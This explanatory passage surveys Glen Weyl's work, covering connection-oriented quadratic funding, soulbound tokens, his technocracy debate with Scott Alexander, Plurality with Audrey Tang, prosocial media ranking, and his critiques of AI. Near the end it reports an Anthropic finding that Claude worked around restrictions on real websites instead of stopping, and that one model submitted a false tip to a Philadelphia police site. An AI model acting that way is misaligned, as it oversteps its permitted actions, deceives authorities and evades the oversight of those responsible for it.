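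The new rule, connection-oriented quadratic funding, rewards agreement between groups. Suppose four people give $1 each. The original formula gives a match of $12. The new rule gives $4 if the donors are two pairs of colleagues from different firms, and nothing if all four belong to a single group. For each pair of groups, it totals each group's donations, leaving out anyone who belongs to both, and takes the square root of the product of the two totals. In the example with two firms, this is √(2 × 2) = 2, which is counted once in each direction to give the $4 match.

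Gitcoin introduced the rule in late 2023 and let managers choose between it, the old formula and a blend of the two. Miller and colleagues counted 38 rounds since then, which distributed about $4.5 million. Managers used the new rule or a blend in 32 of them (84 percent), which distributed about $4 million (89 percent of the money). The paper, however, gives 89 percent as the share of rounds.

All eight managers thought the new rule distributed money better. Four worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a donation no longer reliably increased a project's match. One objected that it penalises donors who reach the same good judgement independently.

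Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors in five groups. The new rule did at least as well as the old formula however much the donors cared about one another. But the simulations had a single project and unlimited matching money, so they could not test the complaint that popular projects take money from others. Weyl helped invent both rules, and one author worked part-time at Gitcoin during some of the research. The study also did not measure what the funded projects achieved. The choices made by the managers are better evidence, because the managers were free to keep the old formula.

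### "Decentralized Society"

The new rule depends on knowing which donors belong together. Gitcoin grouped them by the projects they supported because it lacked better information. *Decentralized Society* (Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, 2022) had already proposed a richer source of this information, "soulbound tokens". These are digital certificates that a person holds in a blockchain account, called a Soul, and cannot sell or give away. For example, a university could issue them to its graduates, or a conference to its attendees. The issuer could also revoke them.

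"Decentralized Society: Finding Web3's Soul" describes many uses for soulbound tokens. A lender could judge a borrower by her record instead of demanding collateral, and someone who lost the keys to her account could recover it if members of enough of her communities vouched for her. The tokens could also correct quadratic funding. If most citizens of China gave $1 each to one cause, the original formula would give that cause the whole matching pool. With tokens, donors with many affiliations in common would count as only partly separate people. Weyl and his colleagues offered a first formula for this discount and said that nobody had yet studied which formula would be best.

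Gitcoin later looked at existing blockchain records of event attendance and of membership in organisations. Only about 20 percent of its donors had either kind.

The proposal raised worries about privacy. Barrett (2022), in *Your whole identity could soon live in 'Soulbound tokens' on web3*, described the result as "a permanent record of merits and attributes". Harry Halpin, an adviser to the project Panoramix, had warned CoinDesk in 2018 about systems that "demand a single identity". Under the 2022 proposal, people could use pseudonyms and hold more than one Soul. The authors expected people to begin with facts they would put on a CV.

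For more sensitive facts, Weyl and colleagues proposed "programmable privacy", in which each token would carry its own rules about who may see, change or profit from the information. They rejected the simpler idea that each person owns her data, as Weyl had in his 2020 essay. They noted that in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook users had passed on information about their friends without the friends' consent. However, privacy conflicts with the discount, because donors can avoid the discount by hiding a shared membership.

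Tokens could also be used to coerce people. The paper acknowledged that governments might use them to control migration, that homeowners might use them to gain extra votes and block new housing, and that lenders might automate redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. It argued that existing systems already discriminate in ways that are hard to see, and that tokens would expose this discrimination so people could contest it. Exposure helps only people with the means to contest a decision. Pseudonyms also offer limited protection, because a lender can turn away anyone who declines to show their tokens.

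### The dispute over technocracy

The designs are also demanding for the public, and Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl had conceded that quadratic funding would strike many people as "bizarre". In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) made this kind of difficulty central to a broader warning about technocracy. He used the term to mean leaving most policy to experts trained in formal methods, with the public judging only the results.

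Weyl argued that every formal model leaves things out, and that the gaps tend to reflect the narrow experience of the people who built it. Outsiders notice the gaps first, but experts accept their input only as votes, prices or clicks. He pointed out that experts write papers and argue in seminars when they communicate with each other, which suggests that they know how little votes, prices and clicks can convey. Experts therefore discover their mistakes only after the mistakes have done harm. His examples included the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, when Soviet leaders treated warnings about food supplies as enemy propaganda, and recent auctions of radio spectrum, which he thought were so complicated that insiders could profit from them.

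Weyl wanted designers to aim for "fidelity", meaning that a system accounts for more of the real world, and "legibility", meaning that outsiders understand it well enough to criticise and adapt it. The two often conflict. He gave early Apple computers as an example of legibility and contrasted them with his own employer's. Gitcoin's later rule gains fidelity by accounting for donors' ties but loses legibility, because a donor can no longer easily work out what effect her dollar will have.

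Weyl aimed much of the essay at the rationalists, an online community devoted to reasoning more accurately, and at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide where donations do the most good. He also criticised work on aligning AI with human values, comparing it to asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public when it would be better to have no dictator. He included mechanism design and much of *Radical Markets* in the criticism.

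Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist writer, replied on his blog in 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He argued that Weyl had picked only failures and left out successes that fit the same description, such as compulsory vaccination, school desegregation and the interstate highways. He also argued that some of the failures did not match Weyl's definition, because Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no training in planning, and the architect of Brasília, Brazil's planned capital, did not first test his design on one village and compare it with another.

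Alexander mainly argued that formal rules protect people from biased judgement. An admissions officer can quietly reject Asian applicants one at a time, but anyone can inspect a formula that weights test scores. He cited research in which a formula diagnosed psychosis better than doctors, even those who had the formula to help them. He also noted that, a few months before Covid-19, Weyl had included biological catastrophes among the "extremely unlikely" risks that preoccupied effective altruists.

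In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he knew too little about what rationalists believed. He said he was best known as a designer of mechanisms and had written the essay partly as self-criticism. He did not oppose formal rules, but thought societies should adopt them through public discussion, in terms that people with different ways of thinking could accept. He also rejected two of Alexander's examples. He argued that desegregation followed decades of community activism, and that Taiwan, which he considered the most successful country against Covid, had relied on Audrey Tang, who he said had been repelled by the rationalist movement in Silicon Valley.

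The two men agree on more than the exchange suggests. Alexander values formal rules partly because the public can inspect them, which is close to what Weyl means by legibility. They differ more over what should happen when people understand a plan and still object. Alexander's example was the San Francisco Bay Area, where planners consult neighbours, who then block new housing. Weyl did not respond to that example. Another critic, in *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat*, used the Covid example against him, noting that Weyl had helped write the Harvard roadmap, an expert plan that the critic thought much worse than Tang's approach.

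## Plurality with Audrey Tang, and Weyl's views on AI

Weyl had held up Audrey Tang's response to Covid as an example to the rationalists, and Tang was also changing Weyl's ideas. In *Why I am a pluralist*, published by RadicalxChange, Weyl wrote that since *Radical Markets* he had learned most from three fellow board members: Tang, Danielle Allen and Christopher Kulendran Thomas. Weyl and Tang then wrote *Plurality: The Future of Collaborative Technology and Democracy* with a community of volunteers and launched it in May 2024.

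In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang argue that digital tools can help people cooperate across social differences. They present this as a path between techno-libertarianism, which relies on free individuals and markets to use technology well, and centralized governance of AI. Neither leaves much room for congregations, unions or towns, groups that Weyl had criticized *Radical Markets* for omitting. The book's title comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that politics exists because many different people share the world. The book also draws on Allen's idea of a connected society, in which people often form ties across social divisions.

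### Taiwan's example

Much of the evidence in *Plurality* comes from Taiwan. Its chapter *The Life of a Digital Democracy* begins with g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a movement of civic hackers who started building better versions of government websites in 2012. Some of these became more popular than the originals, and ministers began to adopt them. In spring 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for about three weeks over a trade agreement with China, and g0v volunteers broadcast and documented the occupation. The speaker accepted the protesters' demand for a review process. A cabinet minister, Jaclyn Tsai, then recruited Tang as a "reverse mentor", a young outsider who advises a minister.

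Volunteers from g0v later created vTaiwan, which takes a disputed policy from proposal through public discussion to legislation. It is best known for using Polis, a program in which people write short statements and react to other people's. Polis groups people who react similarly and highlights the statements that win support in every group. It scores each statement by multiplying the levels of support in the different groups.

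Suppose two groups are the same size. If 95 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other accept a statement, its average support is 62.5 percent and its score is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. If 60 percent of each group accept another statement, its average support is slightly lower, but its score is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, so Polis ranks the second statement higher.

At its peak, vTaiwan had about 200,000 users, roughly 1 percent of the population. Participants discussed 28 issues in detail, and 80 percent of them led to legislative action. Most concerned technology, such as ride sharing and posting intimate images without consent. Participation fell when Covid stopped face-to-face meetings. The process also demanded a lot from volunteers, and the government had no duty to respond.

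Tang's office supported a simpler platform, Join, on which officials must answer any proposal that gets enough support. About half of Taiwan's population has used it, and it averages 11,000 visitors a day.

The 80 percent figure comes from a book co-written by Tang, who helped create vTaiwan, and it does not show what parliament would have done otherwise. Weyl and Tang say that tracing the effects of so many projects is beyond the book's scope. Comparing the two platforms is more informative, because people kept using the one where officials had to respond, although it also required less of them and covered more subjects.

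### Writing the book in the open

Weyl and Tang tried to produce the book using the methods it describes. They wrote it on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code, and gave up the copyright. Volunteers have translated it into more than a dozen languages.

Plurality's *Plural Management Protocol* sets out how the community would govern the text. Contributors would earn credits when the community accepted their changes. They could spend these credits to prioritize tasks through a form of quadratic funding, or to vote for or against proposed changes through quadratic voting.

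Voters would also bet on the result. Besides the quadratic cost, each vote required a stake of one credit, which returned two credits if the community decided the voter's way. Suppose v votes cost v²/100 credits. Ten votes then cost 1 credit plus a stake of 10, so the voter gains 9 credits if her side wins and loses 11 if it does not. If she is 75 percent sure of the outcome, she does best with 25 votes, for an average gain of 6.25 credits. The protocol's formula gives 12.5 votes, which appears to be a mistake because the average gain would be only about 4.7 credits.

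The bet lets newcomers earn credits by helping to review changes. But it also rewards them for guessing what the majority will do, so the totals are a weaker measure of how much people care.

Microsoft Research calls *Plurality* "the world's first fully open-source, democratically governed book", but according to the project's own documentation, Weyl and Tang were the initial maintainers and the community would not get full control until after printing. Under the protocol, the largest holders, most likely Weyl and Tang themselves, were also expected to provide matching credits.

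Two organisations continue the research. The Plural Technology Collaboratory, Weyl's group at Microsoft, began in October 2022 under another name. It develops technology to support diverse communities, and used its GitRules software to govern the book. The Plurality Institute is a network of academics outside Microsoft, in fields such as computer science and sociology. It existed by 2023 at the latest, since it was active before the Microsoft group changed its name. Weyl also co-founded and co-chairs the Faith, Family and Technology Network, one of the Collaboratory's partners.

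### "Prosocial Media"

Weyl and Tang extended the ideas behind Polis to social media. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) starts from the complaint that platforms use data about people's communities but hide those communities from the people in them. Someone who sees a popular post cannot tell whether the whole country agrees with it or only people like her.

The authors want platforms to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone can see the emperor is naked, but nothing happens until a child laughs and they all realise the others can see it too.

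The platform would first look for communities in its data. It could use lists of who follows whom, the groups people have joined, their likes and dislikes, and what they watch. AI models could also interpret their comments. Communities would overlap, so one person might belong to a church, a union and a city. Each community would need members who agreed to take part and an administrator whom the platform accepted as legitimate. A city's administrator would naturally be the government's communications office, while a movement like #MeToo might not have one until somebody came forward. Members could vote to replace an administrator.

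Each post would then carry a label. If people across a community's internal divisions accept the post, the label might read "Americans agree on this". The authors call such a post bridging. If the post represents one side of an argument, the label might read "Americans are debating this", with a link to the other side. They call this balancing. The same post could be bridging among Republicans and divisive among Americans as a whole.

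The platform would rank posts by giving each one a score in each community, equal to the interest it attracts multiplied by the greater of its bridging strength and its divisive strength. A user's feed would combine these scores, giving more weight to the communities she is most devoted to and to those that pay for prominence.

Suppose a woman is equally devoted to her church and her union. A post about a food bank scores 0.8 in the church and 0.1 in the union, and a post about wages scores 0.4 and 0.6. With a weight of 0.5 for each group, the food bank post totals 0.45 and the wages post 0.50, so the wages post gets more of her attention. If the church pays to double its weight to 1, the totals become 0.85 and 0.70, and the food bank post moves ahead.

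Communities would pay according to how often people saw the content they sponsored. Individuals could subscribe to give more weight to content that helps them make sense of conflicts among their own communities. Both could accept advertising instead of paying. The money would go to the platform and to the people who made the posts.

Weyl and colleagues say they have not formally shown that the system would have the properties they expect. One weakness is that the ranking formula favors whichever side of an argument attracts more interest. If two opposing posts are equally typical of their factions but one attracts three times as much interest, it gets three times the score. The label would help a curious reader find the other side, but her feed could still be lopsided.

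Another difficulty is that attention is limited, so a rich community that buys prominence takes it from others. The authors propose subsidies for underserved and emerging communities, but the platform would then have to decide who deserves them.

X's Community Notes feature is the closest working example. It attaches a note to a post only when users with different perspectives rate the note helpful. Weyl wrote in 2026 that these notes roughly halve resharing of the posts they annotate. This supports labelling by agreement across groups but does not test whether communities would pay for such content.

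### AI as an ideology

Weyl began publicly criticizing AI with Jaron Lanier, his co-author on data as labor. In *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (WIRED, 2020), they described "AI" as the belief that a small technical elite can and should build systems that become independent of most people and eventually replace them, rather than as any particular technique. They were enthusiastic about techniques such as neural networks.

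They proposed instead describing the same software in terms of the people who make it work. When a program learns to tell cats from dogs, they would say that people had supplied examples that defined the difference precisely for the first time. They thought that talk of learning machines hides this work and makes it easier for companies not to pay for it. In their view, China's main advantage in AI was its large workforce of data labellers, more than its surveillance.

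Weyl and Lanier expected readers to object that AI was beginning to train itself. They replied that this works only for precisely defined problems, such as chess and some questions in science and mathematics. They called these cases rare and said that even there, human teams using AI usually outperformed AI alone.

Weyl gave a more philosophical reason in an interview with Soham Mehta, *Glen Weyl on the Epistemology of Economics*, where he compared any intelligence to a map. A subway map and a topographical map each leave out most of the city, and neither can replace the other. He therefore expected intelligence to branch into many kinds that depend on one another, and rejected the idea of a point at which machines supersede people.

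*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) developed this into a longer argument. Weyl wrote it with six others, including Danielle Allen and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The paper argued that the leading laboratories aimed to match and surpass people and to make machines autonomous, and that these aims concentrated money and decisions in a few hands. It called the result "both unproductive and dangerous".

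The argument about productivity depends on how close a machine is to human ability. Improving a machine far below or far above human level displaces few additional workers. Near human level, a small improvement can displace many workers while adding little to economic output. The authors therefore thought human parity was a poor target. They preferred systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it does something people do badly and helps medical researchers with the rest of their work.

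This is a good reason to prefer some projects to others, but it is a weaker argument against a laboratory whose AI passes quickly through human level on the way to something much better. The historical evidence is also indirect. The authors cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality in recent decades, but acknowledge that this automation did not use what is now called AI.

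Their argument about danger relies on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once a system pursues it hard enough. For example, a platform that maximises clicks may promote outrage. Siddarth and colleagues thought autonomous systems with ambitious goals were especially prone to this, and that much alignment research made the same mistake by taking autonomy for granted. They preferred limited systems that work closely with people. In a footnote, they welcomed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines remain uncertain about their goals and keep checking with humans, though they thought it undermined the aim of autonomy.

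The authors disclosed that Microsoft, which employed some of them, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI. They compared concentrating money in so few hands to Soviet central planning. They praised Copilot, a programming assistant from OpenAI and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, as an example of AI that works with people.

### Superintelligence without machines

In late 2025 Weyl gave lectures titled "How to Be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For" at Harvard and Columbia. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports his claim that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligent, because they can do things no person can do alone. He wanted engineers to treat AI as another way of mapping and extending human relationships.

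His example was kaizen, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement in factories. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which they used to improve their own steps. He warned at Columbia that AI trained on a divided society would inherit its divisions, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute. For instance, people badly misjudge how far their political opponents tolerate violence, so even well-informed people may find it hard to act together.

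A corporation is certainly more capable than any of its employees, but this does not settle whether a machine could become more capable than a corporation, which is what people who worry about superintelligence usually want to know.

Weyl also said that digital systems separated from people are "dangerous because they don't have the feedback to maintain homeostasis", the ability to keep themselves stable. He added that such systems are "not useful" because they are not part of production or human participation.

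The claim about usefulness looks weaker after November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

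Weyl can fairly point out that a person was involved, and that the model had learned from generations of mathematicians. In 2020 he and Lanier also made an exception for precisely defined problems. But they treated that exception as minor, and it now includes one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof was also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A system needs some way of finding its mistakes, and in mathematics a proof checker can do much of this without a person. Weyl's claim is more plausible in politics or management, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

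The danger he described has better support. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune covered the incident in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

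Nobody was watching closely enough to correct the model, which fits Weyl's point about feedback. However, the model could reach the police only because it was connected to the outside world. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which further separated the models from people. Weyl's phrase covers both a lack of supervision and a lack of contact, but in this case the safer course was more supervision and less contact.

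### Reverse alignment

In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a July 2026 essay in Noema, Weyl pays much more attention to how fast AI is improving. He wrote it with James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who had also worked on "How AI Fails Us", and Chris White, who directs the Microsoft laboratory to which Weyl's group belongs. They had support from a coalition of 23 people and some help from AI.

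Weyl and colleagues begin with an event from the month before, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for every customer. Weyl and colleagues say they share much of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's concern that AI is advancing much faster than the institutions meant to govern it. But they think companies have detailed plans for building and aligning AI and only vague ones for preparing society. They call the work of preparing society "reverse alignment", which means redesigning institutions, skills, norms and laws so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits.

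They expect three kinds of failure without it. In "productivity without prosperity", companies reorganise work faster than people can retrain, move or bargain, so most people gain little. In "execution without verification", AI produces text, images and code so cheaply that people cannot check them all or establish who is responsible. In "capacity without constraint", governments and large organisations use AI to monitor people and enforce rules more cheaply, while courts and rights of appeal fall behind.

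The last of these rests on the observation that investigating somebody used to take a lot of work, which discouraged officials from pursuing weak or vindictive cases. If AI does that work, even an accurate and obedient system could make a government more oppressive. The authors propose permanent records of government decisions made with AI, and public legal models that would help citizens contest them.

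In the essay, Weyl and colleagues also return to the idea of paying people for data. The usual objection is that valuing each piece of data would use up most of the value the data creates. They answer that AI companies already make the necessary measurements. Scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its training data grows, would show the data's total value, and the companies' choices about how much of each source to include would show how to divide it. Organisations like those that collect music royalties could then pay the creators.

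If a company values the improvement from a body of data at $100 million, and news should get 20 percent of the weight, news publishers would share $20 million. This makes a price easier to imagine, but a scaling law measures how well a model performs, so someone still has to convert performance into dollars. Dividing the money within a category is also difficult. If two newspapers carry the same story, removing one may barely affect the model, while removing both may hurt it a lot. The companies also hold the measurements and would have a reason to understate what they owe.

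Weyl's position in the essay differs in some ways from his earlier one. In 2020 he and Lanier called the idea of AI replacing people a "mirage", and in 2021 he and his co-authors wanted to move research and funding away from autonomous general intelligence. In 2026 he and his co-authors take seriously the companies' evidence that models are helping to build their successors, and say alignment researchers have "rightly focused" on compatibility with human values. They ask for investment in institutions to match the investment in AI, and say they do not want to temper enthusiasm for what AI can do.

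His view of intelligence has changed less. The remedies in the essay's final part, "Becoming Superintelligence, Together", still depend on cooperation between communities. Some of the change in tone may come from writing with a large coalition, although "How AI Fails Us" was also a joint work. But accepting the companies' account of the pace makes his programme harder to carry out. According to the essay, industrialization, electrification and the internet each required decades of deliberate investment in new institutions, and a coalition that shares Amodei's alarm cannot count on having decades.
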